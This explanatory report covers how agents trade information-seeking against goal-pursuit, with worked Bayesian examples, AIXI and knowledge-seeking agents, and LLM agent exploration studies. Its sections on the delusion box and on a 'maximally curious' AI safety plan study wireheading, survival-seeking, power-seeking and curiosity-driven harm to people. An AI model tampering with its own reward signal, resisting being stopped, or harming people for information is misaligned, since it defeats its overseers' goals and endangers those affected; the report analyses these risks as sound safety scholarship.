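# Balancing information-seeking and goal-pursuit in one objective: how the weight between them can be set

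## Acting to learn and acting to achieve

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a robot, or a program that writes and runs code. When an agent does not know everything relevant to its choice, an action can help by bringing about a result the agent wants or by providing information it needs. For example, a doctor can start a treatment or order a scan first, and a programmer can ship a fix or write a test for it first. Control engineers, statisticians, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have all developed ways to combine these two benefits into a single quantity for the agent to maximise. Many of those quantities contain one adjustable number, the weight, which sets how much of the result the agent will give up for a given amount of information. Someone has to choose the weight, and no single value suits every task.

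### Epistemic and pragmatic actions

The usual names for the two kinds of action, pragmatic and epistemic, come from a study of the video game Tetris. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) recorded the keystrokes of people playing the game, in which shapes fall one at a time down a narrow screen and the player turns and shifts each one to fit it among those at the bottom. They call an action pragmatic when its main function is to bring the player physically closer to the goal, and epistemic when its main function is to improve the player's thinking by reducing memory load, mental steps or the chance of error. Tetris is a difficult setting in which to look for epistemic actions, because time is short and an efficient player should make only the moves needed to place each shape.

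A piece with four orientations arrives in a random one, so putting it in place should take 1.5 turns on average, but real players turned every type of piece more often than necessary. They made some of these turns before the piece was fully on the screen. At medium speed a piece takes about half a second to come into view, and turning it exposes the hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players turned pieces early more often when this would help them identify the shape, because the visible part could belong to several shapes that start in the same column. They did not do so more often when the column alone identified the shape, although none of them reported in interviews having noticed that shapes start in different columns.

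A rarer habit is even harder to explain as a move toward the goal. In about 1% of drops, the player first moved the piece to the side wall and back, which takes time and leaves the board unchanged. These drops started 19 to 20 squares up on average, compared with 13 to 16 for ordinary drops, and players are most likely to misjudge the column on a long drop. Later researchers disagree about whether such moves become more or less common with skill, but the distinction between acting to learn and acting to achieve does not depend on the answer.

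Kirsh and Maglio's category of epistemic action is slightly broader than this report needs. It includes turning a fully visible piece, which reveals nothing new about the world and only saves the effort of turning the piece in one's head. This report considers only actions that reduce uncertainty as epistemic. The *epistemic value* of an action is the value of the reduction in uncertainty that the agent expects from it. Its *pragmatic value* is the value of the outcomes the agent expects it to bring about, judged by the agent's goals.

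One action can have both epistemic and pragmatic value. A blog post, *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs*, shows this with three small simulations of partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), the standard model of acting on a state one cannot see directly. On a grid with a noisy position sensor, every move yields about as much information as any other, so the agent heads for its goal. On a grid where the goal is hidden in one of three corners, the informative moves are also the promising ones. In a maze whose only signpost lies away from both possible goals, the agent's first two moves serve only to find out where to go. The post concludes that epistemic and pragmatic value are two dimensions, not opposite ends of one. A weight between them therefore combines two scores that every action has.

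### Dual control

Engineers had faced the same two aims three decades before the Tetris study. *Dual control theory. I* (Feldbaum, 1960) introduced dual control, and *On a class of dual control learning systems* (Feldbaum, 1964) described it as a combination of trial actions "of a cognitive nature" and directive actions that bring the plant (the system being controlled, such as a rocket or a chemical reactor) to the required state. A signal sent to an imperfectly understood plant steers it, and the plant's response reveals something about how it works, so the controller should account for both effects when choosing the signal.

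Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last decision to the first, gives the optimal dual controller, one that balances learning about a system with controlling it. The computation is generally intractable, however, as Corva (2026) notes in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*. *Dual-control based approach to batch process operation under uncertainty* (2019) compares two kinds of approximation. An explicit method can add a probing term to the controller's objective, with a weight that sets how much probing matters relative to performance. An implicit method has the controller predict how probing will improve its later performance, so that it probes only as much as the improvement justifies. The implicit method takes more computation but leaves no weight for the designer to tune, so the explicit method's weight can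 be seen as a substitute for that prediction when computation is limited.

An explicit method also needs a way to choose which uncertainty to reduce. *Sequential learning and control* (2023) notes that later versions consider how much the uncertainty affects the cost the controller minimizes, since many of a plant's properties don't affect the task.

### A machine with an unknown fault

A small example puts numbers on all these terms. A machine has broken down because of either fault A or fault B, which are equally likely. The agent can carry out the repair for A or for B. The right repair earns a reward of +1, the wrong one earns −1, and either ends the episode. Before choosing a repair, the agent can run a test as often as it likes. Each test subtracts 0.2 from the total reward and identifies the fault correctly 90% of the time, with errors independent across runs.

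The agent's *belief state*, b, is its current set of probabilities over what it does not know:

b(s) = P(s | everything observed so far)

Here s is A or B, and the belief state starts at 50% for each. If the test result is A, the probability of A becomes (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9 by Bayes' rule.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a belief state is:

H(b) = −Σ b(s) ln b(s)

Entropy is zero when the agent is certain and highest when every possibility is equally likely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*. A fair coin toss and the agent's starting belief about the machine each have an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. When one of two possibilities has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, the entropy is 0.325 nats.

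The *information gain* of an action is the fall in entropy that the agent expects from the observation o that will follow:

IG(a) = H(b) − E[H(b after o)]

The average runs over the possible observations, each counted by how probable the agent thinks it is. For two tests in a row, with the first one reading A, the figures are these:

| Belief in A before the test | Test reads | Probability of that reading | Belief in A afterwards | Entropy afterwards (nats) |
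|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A | 0.50 | 90% | 0.325 |
| 50% | B | 0.50 | 10% | 0.325 |
| 90% | A | 0.82 | 98.8% | 0.066 |
| 90% | B | 0.18 | 50% | 0.693 |

The first test leaves 0.325 nats whichever way it comes out, so its information gain is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. The second test leaves 0.82 × 0.066 + 0.18 × 0.693 = 0.179 nats on average, and its gain is 0.325 − 0.179 = 0.146 nats. It is the same instrument at the same price, and it now yields two fifths of what it did. (The last row of the table is worth a look too. A contrary reading puts the agent back where it started, more uncertain than it was a moment ago. Information gain is never negative on average, but a particular observation can raise entropy.)

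The pragmatic side needs an *expected payoff*, the average of what an action pays over the agent's belief state:

E[payoff | a] = Σ b(s) × payoff(a, s)

Repairing for A gives an average reward of 0 at the 50% belief and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 at the 90% belief. A test gives a reward of −0.2 at either belief.

*Regret* is how far an outcome falls short of the best available one. An agent that knew the fault would receive +1 immediately, so an agent that tests once and then makes the right repair has a regret of 0.2, and one that guesses wrongly without testing has a regret of 2. The *horizon* is the number of later decisions in which the agent can use what it learns now. The agent can use a test result to choose the repair. The repair's outcome would also reveal the fault, but the episode ends before the agent can use that information, so the example sets a repair's information gain to zero.

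### One objective with a weight

The general form adds the two values. At each step the agent chooses the action a that maximises

E[payoff | a] + β × IG(a)

where β, the weight, is the amount of pragmatic value the agent gives up for one nat of information. Its unit is payoff per nat, which already hints at trouble when the payoffs change scale. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Curiosity*, use this form to choose experiments, with a penalty for expected regret where the formula above has expected payoff, and describe the weight as an exchange rate between the two. They let it vary over time; a rule that sets or changes the weight while the agent runs is a governor. Active inference, a theory of behaviour that began in neuroscience, joins the same two terms in a quantity named expected free energy, as Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal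 design, and expected utility*, explain.

Applying the formula only to the immediate payoff, without planning ahead, gives a *one-step score*. For the broken machine, the agent's choice then depends on the weight β. With β = 0.1, the first test scores −0.2 + 0.037 = −0.163 and repairing without a test scores 0, so the agent repairs with only a 50% chance of being right. With β = 1, the first test scores 0.168, so the agent runs it. Once its belief reaches 90%, a second test scores −0.054 and the repair scores 0.8, so it stops testing. With β = 10, the second test scores 1.26, which is more than the repair's 0.8, so the agent runs it.

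The weight β can affect which action is chosen only if the available actions differ in information gain. Corva examines a well-known class of systems where they don't differ, linear systems with Gaussian noise in which the control signal is added to the state. Every action there has the same information gain, so the second term raises all the scores equally and β has no effect on the choice. In Corva's smallest example, an agent can stay where it is or move two units away. With constant sensor noise, the two actions are equally informative. If the noise instead grows with distance from the starting point, staying gains about 0.55 nats and moving about 0.17, so β can affect the choice.

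### When an AI agent stops looking

For AI agents, the weight on information-seeking determines when to stop investigating and act. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, study this in agents built on large language models (LLMs), where gathering information adds computing fees and delay and tries the user's patience. A coding agent, for example, can test its code before relying on it, which adds some expense and delay, but usually less than running buggy code would. In their simplest task, one of several boxes holds a prize. The agent may check a box, which multiplies its eventual reward by a discount γ, or commit to a guess. The best policy is to commit once one box has a probability above γ of holding the prize. If each check reduces the reward by 10% (γ = 0.9), the agent should keep checking until it is more than 90% sure; if each check reduces it by 40%, the agent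 need only be more than 60% sure.

Deployed agents often follow fixed habits instead of such a rule. Ding and colleagues note that ChatGPT's Deep Research always asks one round of clarifying questions before it searches, and that coding agents such as SWE-agent start by reading the existing codebase. *CaRT* (2025) treats whether to continue or terminate as a choice the model makes at every step. In medical diagnosis, for example, the model should gather information until it has enough to answer, and then answer.

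According to *Curiosity is Knowledge* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026), an agent with too little curiosity exploits myopically and leaves its uncertainty unresolved, while one with too much explores needlessly and accumulates regret. Two experiments on LLM agents found too little curiosity. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose which of two peers to delegate work to in each of 50 rounds, over 30 runs. A standard rule that gives extra weight to less-tried options (upper confidence bound, or UCB) came to choose the better peer more often while still trying the other occasionally. The LLM agents mostly committed to one peer within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one.

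The other experiment, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), compared the intent to explore that models expressed in their reasoning with how novel their chosen experiments were. For the reasoning model working alone, expressed intent had no detectable correlation with two of the three measures of exploration. All three correlations turned positive once the model had a tool that estimated uncertainty. These models have no explicit β, so "too low a weight" describes their behavior, not a setting that someone could raise. Still, the result fits the formula, because an information term needs an estimate of uncertainty for β to multiply, and an instruction to be more curious does not supply one.

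## What happens at the two extremes

With β at zero, the one-step score counts only the immediate payoff. In the repair example, a test scores −0.2 and either repair scores 0, so the agent repairs without ever testing, and its expected payoff is 0. If it tested once and then made the repair that the reading pointed to, its expected payoff would be −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6. Even a test that scored −0.01 would lose to an immediate repair, because the benefit of testing comes from the next action, which the score doesn't count.

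The agent also should not test more than once. After one reading of A, a second test either confirms a repair already worth 0.8 or takes the agent back to 50%. The second test has an expected value of only about 0.71, even if the agent plans to test again after a contrary reading. The highest expected value of any plan at the start is therefore 0.6, and both extremes fall below it.

### How a greedy agent locks in a mistake

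A repair ends the episode, so a blind repair can be at most one mistake. When an agent faces the same choice repeatedly, it can repeat a mistake forever if it is greedy, meaning that it always takes the option with the highest expected immediate payoff. The simplest case is the bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which the agent picks one of several options each round and sees only that option's payoff.

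Suppose that option 1 succeeds 60% of the time and option 2 succeeds 50% of the time. The agent tries each once, then always picks whichever has the higher average so far. In one run out of five (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2), option 1 fails on its first try and option 2 succeeds. Option 1 now has an average of zero. Option 2's average will fall towards 50% but never reach zero, because it includes a success, so the agent never tries option 1 again and never corrects its estimate. On average, it gets 0.1 fewer successes per round than if it always chose option 1, or about 100 fewer over 1,000 rounds.

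(A wrong belief of this kind can also be harmless. In 30% of runs option 1 succeeds and option 2 fails, and the agent then underrates option 2 for good, which costs it nothing.)

Economists use the term incomplete learning for cases where a decision-maker settles on a worse option without ever learning that another is better. Michael Rothschild described this in 1974 for a shop that does not know how well its goods will sell at each of two prices. Even if the shop plans its price experiments optimally, it can settle on the less profitable price and stay there. Planning more than one step ahead therefore reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

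The same holds for AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans its actions to maximise expected reward. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis that implements AIXI and its variants on small problems, presents a theorem that in some environments, with probability one, AIXI falls short of the best attainable value by a fixed amount at all times after some point. The agent eventually concludes that its current policy (its rule for choosing actions) is good enough and that the reward it expects to gain from further exploration would not make up for the reward it expects to lose.

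Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, attribute AIXI's insufficient exploration to two causes. AIXI gives more weight to the present than the future, which discourages exploration. It also learns the true value of the policy it follows, but in general not what would have happened had it acted otherwise. A bad prior makes the problem worse. For almost any computable policy, there is a prior under which AIXI keeps following that policy as long as it yields more than some small reward. A system that only observes and predicts would overcome such a prior, because the data it receives don't depend on its beliefs. These are existence proofs, so they don't establish how often AIXI would get locked into a policy in ordinary tasks.

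An agent that has to learn a model of its world from its own experience can fall into a related trap, the *bad bootstrap*. It starts with a poor model and takes the action that this model rates highest, so its new data come from one small part of the world and the model improves only there. A walking robot that discovers early on that shuffling moves it forward may learn to predict shuffling very well and never collect the data it would need to predict a stride. Its predictions about what it does are accurate, so it has no sign that anything is wrong. Sajid and colleagues describe this as a known weakness of maximising expected utility alone, which confines the agent to particular parts of its environment and leads it to settle on suboptimal behaviour.

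### An agent that only wants to know

Information-seeking without a goal is common in Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics. Li and colleagues explain that statisticians in this field choose experiments to learn as much as possible about unknown quantities, often with no measure of performance. This suits a laboratory where somebody else will use the results, but it works poorly for the broken machine.

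An agent that scores actions by information gain alone never repairs the machine. Both repairs have a gain of zero, and a test always has some gain, even though it falls to 0.002 nats by the fourth test if the readings keep agreeing. By the sixth test the agent has spent 1.2, which is more than the right repair would earn. With a very high weight such as β = 10, the agent runs a second test that it should have skipped, but it repairs after two agreeing readings, when a third test scores 0.01 and the repair scores 0.98. Under any finite weight, a repair eventually outscores another test in this example, because the gain from a test shrinks while its price stays the same.

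In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau proposed a general agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely, so, unlike a reward-maximising agent such as AIXI, it doesn't need someone to supply its rewards. Aslanides finds this design attractive partly because it removes the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, and because knowledge is an objective quantity once the designer has chosen a set of possible environments and a starting belief. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter note that the implementations of knowledge-seeking and reward-seeking agents differ only in the utility function.

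There are two main versions. Let w be the agent's probabilities over the environments it might be in, and ξ(e) the probability it gave in advance to an observation e. The utility of seeing e is then

information-seeking: u(e) = H(w before e) − H(w after e)

entropy-seeking: u(e) = −ln ξ(e)

The information-seeking agent values a fall in its uncertainty about which environment it is in, so its expected utility is the information gain defined earlier. The entropy-seeking agent values surprise: the less probable the observation, the higher the utility. Its expected utility is the entropy of its own prediction. That entropy is the sum of two parts, the information gain and the noise that would remain even if the agent knew everything about its environment. The machine test shows the difference:

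| Belief in A before the test | Entropy-seeking value (nats) | Information-seeking value (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| 90% | 0.471 | 0.146 |
| 98.8% | 0.346 | 0.021 |
| 99.9% | 0.327 | 0.002 |

The gap between the columns is always 0.325 nats, the entropy of an instrument that gives a wrong reading one time in ten. The gap disappears when nothing is random, and the two agents then have the same objective. When there is randomness, the entropy-seeking agent still values a test after it has almost nothing left to learn from it, so it can keep seeking out noise.

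In deterministic environments, both agents are asymptotically optimal, meaning that the value of the agent's policy, measured by its own utility, converges to the best possible. In random environments, this guarantee holds only for the information-seeking version. Leike and Hutter add that the information-seeking agent comes to predict the results of actions it does not take, which a reward-seeking Bayesian agent can fail to learn. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) show in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that the information-seeking agent does not count noise as information and avoids actions leading into traps it could never leave.

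Even this agent can't settle some questions. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before Tuesday can refute it, and after Tuesday it can always be restated with a later date. These agents are also idealized, and no real computer can run them. Leike and Hutter prove that policies arbitrarily close to the best are *limit computable*, meaning that a program can keep improving its answer and will eventually be right, but can't determine when it has reached the right answer.

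Aslanides ran an approximate version of the information-seeking agent in a 10 × 10 maze where one tile dispenses a reward three times out of four. A reward-seeking agent would find that tile and stay on it. In the run shown in the thesis, the information-seeking agent first reaches the tile at step 72 and moves on because it has not yet visited every tile. By step 200 it has long since visited every tile it can reach, but it is still exploring because its model leaves a little uncertainty about each one.

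Another comparison in the same thesis gave the opposite result. With a simpler model, in which the agent knows the maze and is unsure only where the reward is, the entropy-seeking agents collected clearly more reward on average than the Bayesian agent that was trying to maximise it. Aslanides had no good explanation for this. The agents planned by random sampling over a limited number of steps, so the result may be due to that approximation. It still shows that an agent can find reward by curiosity alone in a small world where the reward is in one undiscovered place.

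Lattimore's BayesExp, described by Aslanides and by Leike and Hutter, uses a knowledge-seeker to fix AIXI's lock-in. At each step it computes how much information it could gain over a stretch of future steps. If the amount exceeds a threshold, it spends that whole stretch exploring. Otherwise it takes one step towards reward. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so the agent never stops exploring for good, but it explores for a shrinking share of the time. With suitable discounting of the future, its average shortfall from the best attainable reward goes to zero in every computable environment, which AIXI cannot guarantee. But endless exploration can be dangerous. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) show that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent with a comparable guarantee ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

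### Three agents in one maze

Sajid and colleagues tested both extremes and a combined objective in the same small simulation. A mouse starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze. A piece of cheese lies in the left or right arm, and the mouse initially considers both equally likely. A cue in the lower arm indicates which arm holds the cheese. The mouse has two moves and cannot leave the left or right arm once it enters. The outcome in an arm matches the cue 98% of the time.

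One simulation compared three mice over 50 trials each. The first maximised expected utility, with a preference of +6 for the arm with the cheese, −6 for the other arm and zero for everything else. The second had no preferences and maximised information gain. The third minimised expected free energy, which combines the two objectives. The cheese switched sides for trials 10 to 12 and again for trial 30. No mouse could carry information from one trial to the next.

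Sajid and colleagues also scored the mice, though the scores did not affect the mice's decisions. A mouse earned 5 points for going to the cue first and then to the cheese, earned 10 for going straight to the cheese, and lost 10 for ending in the wrong arm. A mouse that always guessed without checking the cue would average zero, and one that checked the cue and then found the cheese every time would score 250 over the 50 trials.

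The expected-free-energy mouse went to the cue and then to the cheese in all 50 trials, and scored high. The information-seeking mouse also went to the cue, which showed it where the cheese was. It then stayed there or returned to the centre, because visiting either arm would have given it no new information, and it scored low. This failure differs from endless testing because the mouse had nothing left to learn after the cue, but in both cases the agent doesn't use what it learns. By its own standard the mouse made no mistake, since it had no preferences that would give it a reason to use the information.

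The expected-utility mouse had no settled strategy. On its first move it was equally likely to go to the cue or wait at the centre, and it never went straight to an arm. When it went to the cue, it used what it saw and then went to the right place. When it waited, its second move could take it to either arm or to the cue, by which time the cue was no longer useful. On the first trial it waited and then entered the arm without cheese.

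The simulation's definition of a plan makes this mouse look more short-sighted than it needed to be. Each mouse scored ten fixed sequences of moves, such as "cue, then left arm". A fixed sequence cannot include "go wherever the cue points". At the start of a trial, "cue, then left arm" therefore has the same expected utility as a guess, zero, so visiting the cue looks worthless. A mouse that could plan to follow the cue would expect 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 6 = 5.76 from visiting it first, and would go there without any information term. Sajid and colleagues conclude that maximising expected utility leads to suboptimal behaviour, but their simulation supports this only for an agent that cannot plan to act on what it will learn.

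### The delusion box

Another weakness of goal-seeking agents is that they can try to tamper with the signal they maximise instead of doing the task. Researchers call this failure wireheading, and a knowledge-seeking agent may be free of it. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examine wireheading with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. The agent can write a program that the box uses to change what the agent observes. At first, the box lets everything through unaltered.

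A reward-maximising agent would program the box to show it the maximum reward, 1, at every step. It doesn't need to be sure that the box exists. Let p be the probability it assigns to having a box, and r the average reward it expects if it has a box and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), which assumes perfect reward in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better whenever p exceeds 1 / (2 − r). For an agent that expects an average reward of 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

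Imagine an agent has a box that can control what it observes. If the agent's goal is defined by its observations, it would have the box display the ones that satisfy the goal, which takes fewer steps than achieving it. If the agent instead wants to predict its inputs correctly, it would make the box output something predictable, so that its predictions would always be correct.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, will not use the delusion box consistently. Such an agent gains utility by ruling out possible worlds. It wrote the program that produces the box's display, so all it can learn from the display is that its world contains a delusion box. To rule out more worlds, it needs observations from outside the box, and using the box blocks them.

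Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, which introduces something like death. Under simplifying assumptions, the reward-maximiser now behaves like an agent that aims only to survive, since it needs only to stay intact and keep the box running. The knowledge-seeker also protects itself and becomes more timid, but survival isn't enough to meet its goal because it must keep encountering things it did not expect. Ring and Orseau therefore suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence.

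They argue for these claims but mostly don't prove them, and the central argument concerns an ideal agent that already has full knowledge of its environment. Their knowledge-seeker is also the entropy-seeking kind. If the box had access to real randomness, its output would no longer be predictable, and an agent that values surprise might well want to watch it. There is a stronger case that the information-seeking version is immune.

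The argument does not count against goals in general, either. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes defining an agent's goals over its model of the world instead of its raw inputs. An agent that wants a machine to be repaired, and knows that the delusion box changes only its inputs, has no more reason to use the box than a knowledge-seeking agent does. The proposal requires an accurate model, but an agent without one could also fail in simpler ways, such as mistaking a dangerous object for a harmless one. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) have since extended AIXI to a broad class of utility functions that includes those of Orseau's entropy-seeking agents, so even in this theoretical setting a designer can choose among many goals other than reward and knowledge.

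### Would a maximally curious AI be safe?

In 2023 Elon Musk proposed something close to the information-seeking extreme as a way to make advanced AI safe. He wanted the system built by his new AI company, xAI, to be "maximally curious" and to try to understand the universe. He expected such an AI to favour humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", much as Earth is more interesting than Mars. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes him at length and is one of the fuller criticisms of the idea.

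He thought this better than programming morality into the system, which would require someone to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that training an AI to have certain values gives it a precise description of the opposite values, and that a small disturbance could flip it from one to the other. People online call this the Waluigi effect, after a video-game character who is the opposite of the hero Luigi.

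The proposed objective gives no independent weight to what happens to people. They are safe only as long as leaving them alive and free yields more information than anything else the AI could do with the same resources.

Astral Codex Ten's shortest objection is that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their curiosity usually harms the flies. Curiosity about something allows any treatment of it that yields information. A curious AI might find human suffering as instructive as human flourishing, or give half of humanity good lives and keep the other half as a control group. It might also decide that dissecting a few thousand people and simulating the rest would be quicker than watching an intact society. The simulated people could be as crude as the citizens of a city-building game if that answered the AI's questions with fewer resources.

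Even a benign interest in people may not last. The post observes that scientists have built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, then gone back to other experiments. A pure information-seeker would also move on, because in the machine test the fourth agreeing reading is worth less than a hundredth of the first. Humanity would take much longer to exhaust than a broken machine, but the proposal needs people to stay more informative than every alternative use of the planet, indefinitely. Musk compares people with Mars as it is, but an AI able to rearrange matter could compare them with anything it could build, such as a species of intelligent lizard that it hadn't studied yet.

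Curiosity may also give an AI reasons to seek power. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) examines a related drive, empowerment, which leads an agent to seek states where it has a lot of control over what happens next. Empowerment helps the agent explore and gather broad experience, but the paper finds that it often shows up as power-seeking, and that the agent can then want control for its own sake as well as for what it would bring. This finding does not transfer directly to information gain, which is a different quantity. But an AI that wants to run informative experiments can usually run more of them if it has more control over its surroundings.

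All these objections assume that the AI has the drive its makers intended, and Astral Codex Ten doubts that anyone could arrange this. Training rewards curious-looking behaviour, and many different drives produce the same behaviour during training. An AI that uncovers lost Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune may want to understand the universe. It may instead want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and once powerful enough it could satisfy that wish completely by emptying the solar system. Or it may be curious about things that exist and indifferent to things that don't, in which case it might forbid people to have children because they would add to what it has to keep track of. The post grants that every developer faces this problem, whatever the intended goal, but argues that near misses are unusually dangerous here because the drives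 closest to benign curiosity include a wish to take people apart.

The theory of knowledge-seeking agents offers better replies than those in the post. According to the post, an AI that measured interest by complexity might prefer random noise to people, but an information-seeking agent in Orseau's sense gains nothing from noise. Emptying the solar system would not serve its goal either, because destroying things does not reveal what they would have done. And an agent that avoids inescapable traps has some reason to be careful with anything it cannot replace, including humanity.

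These replies are limited. A trap is a situation that the agent can never leave, so an AI that had scanned every human being and moved on to other subjects would not be in one. Similarly, Ring and Orseau argue that a knowledge-seeker pursues its own objective faithfully, but their model doesn't represent people whom that pursuit could harm. The proofs also assume an agent whose utility function is exactly the formula, so they don't make such an agent easier to train.

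Astral Codex Ten is more sympathetic to Musk's complaint about programmed morality. It agrees that fixing one group's values in an AI is disturbing and could end moral progress for good. It would even welcome an AI that aimed to understand the universe, as long as that was not the whole safety plan. It finds little evidence for the Waluigi effect, in which training an AI toward one trait produces the opposite. After extensive training not to praise Hitler, ChatGPT simply refused to do so, in its author's experience. If the effect were real, it would also undermine training for curiosity, producing an AI that preferred dull moon rocks to people.

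Choosing curiosity as an AI's goal also means choosing its values, and its makers could not undo that choice. If Musk built an AI that followed his orders, he could order it to be as curious as possible and tell it to stop when its experiments became harmful, but an AI with curiosity as its only goal would have no reason to stop.

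## Decide whether a separate information term is needed

A weight on information makes sense only if the agent's objective would otherwise undervalue learning. In classical decision theory, the value of information is exactly how much it improves later decisions. An agent that calculates this value correctly already includes it in its expected payoff, so a bonus for information would count it twice.

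### What an observation is worth

Ronald Howard's *value of information*, from 1966, puts a number on this. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, describes it as the reward a decision-maker would give up to have a clairvoyant resolve the uncertainty before the decision. It is the difference between two expected payoffs:

value of information = E[payoff when choosing after the observation] − E[payoff when choosing now]

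In both cases the agent takes the best action given what it knows at that point. For the broken machine, a clairvoyant who names the fault raises the expected payoff from 0 to 1. The test, which is wrong one time in ten, raises it from 0 to 0.8. Since the test costs 0.2, it is well worth running.

After a first reading of A, a second test is worth much less. If the agent must make a repair right after the second test, it has no reason to switch to the repair for B whichever reading it gets, so the test adds nothing. If the agent can keep testing, a contrary reading (an 18% chance) leaves it in a position worth 0.6 instead of 0, so the second test adds 0.18 × 0.6 = 0.108, still less than its price.

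| What the agent learns | Information gain (nats) | Added payoff, before any price | Added payoff per nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clairvoyant's answer, from 50% | 0.693 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| First test, from 50% | 0.368 | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| Second test, from 90%, then a repair | 0.146 | 0 | 0 |
| Second test, from 90%, more tests allowed | 0.146 | 0.108 | 0.74 |

The payoff gained per nat of information therefore varies, even within one small task, and a large amount of information can add no payoff. Finding out whether the machine's last owner was left-handed might yield 0.693 nats, but it would not help with the repair.

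### Free information never hurts, under conditions

In a short note of 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before it decides. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the proof in full. For each observation o and action a, let

g(o, a) = Σ b(s) × P(o | s) × payoff(a, s)

which is the part of the action's expected payoff that comes from cases where the agent would see o. For the first test on the machine, these parts are:

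| | Test reads A | Test reads B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair for A | +0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Repair for B | −0.40 | +0.40 | 0 |

An agent that decides now has to take a whole row, and the best row total is 0. An agent that waits for the reading can take the best cell in each column, which gives 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80. Picking the best cell column by column can never give less than the best single row:

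Σₒ maxₐ g(o, a) ≥ maxₐ Σₒ g(o, a)

The two sides are equal when one action is at least as good as the others whatever the agent observes, as with the second test.

The idea is older than Good's note. Skyrms found a version in two unpublished manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) points to a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the result to evidence that leaves the observer uncertain of what was observed.

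Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, nevertheless calls the conclusion "clearly false" when stated without restrictions. Skyrms lists the proof's assumptions. The observation must be free, and making it must not change the situation. (In his example, from a film, Costello tests whether a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up.) The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Someone who expects to draw the wrong conclusion from an experiment, or to act against the right one, can have good reason to avoid the experiment.

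The theorem also depends on how the agent evaluates its actions. It holds in Savage's decision theory, which separates the state of the world from what the agent does, but it fails in evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. Skyrms shows this with a variant of Newcomb's problem. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if she expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. She offers the agent a look inside before it chooses, and her predictions are just as reliable for people who accept. An evidential agent would refuse, because it knows that it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque one is empty.

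Wheeler reports the usual defence, that the apparent exceptions are only cases where learning has a hidden downside, which the agent can weigh like any other. That defence works for a test that might damage the machine. It is less convincing for an agent that cannot rely on its own updating, because the problem there is how the agent uses the information. The designer of such an agent should repair the updating before adjusting any weight.

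### Planning over belief states

Good's theorem covers a single observation before a single decision. To apply the same reasoning to a long task, an agent can plan over its belief states. It treats its own probabilities as part of the situation and works out how each action would change them. The value of a belief state b is then

V(b) = maxₐ { E[payoff | a] + γ × Σₒ P(o | b, a) × V(b after o) }

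where γ discounts later rewards. The second term covers everything the agent expects to earn later, given what it will know by then. An informative action raises that term because it leads to better-informed choices, and the formula needs no β. For the machine, with γ = 1, it gives the 0.6 found earlier for testing once and then repairing.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, describe such an agent as one that plans "through its own learning". In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed that it can eat for a guaranteed reward. It can also take a small penalty to check a neighbouring bush, which has better food 10% of the time. If the caterpillar cares enough about the future, it should check the bush, because it can stay there if it finds the better food and otherwise return to the weed for good. If it discounts the future heavily, it should stay on the weed.

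Lidayan and colleagues also call the second case optimal, so the incomplete learning that Rothschild described can still occur. Belief-state planning finds the right amount of exploration for the stated goal, discount and starting beliefs, but it does not guarantee that the agent will discover the truth.

### Why designers add a term anyway

Exact planning over belief states is rarely feasible. The machine problem is easy because one number, the probability of fault A, describes the agent's belief. But an agent with ten actions and ten possible observations at each step has 10²⁰ possible histories over ten steps.

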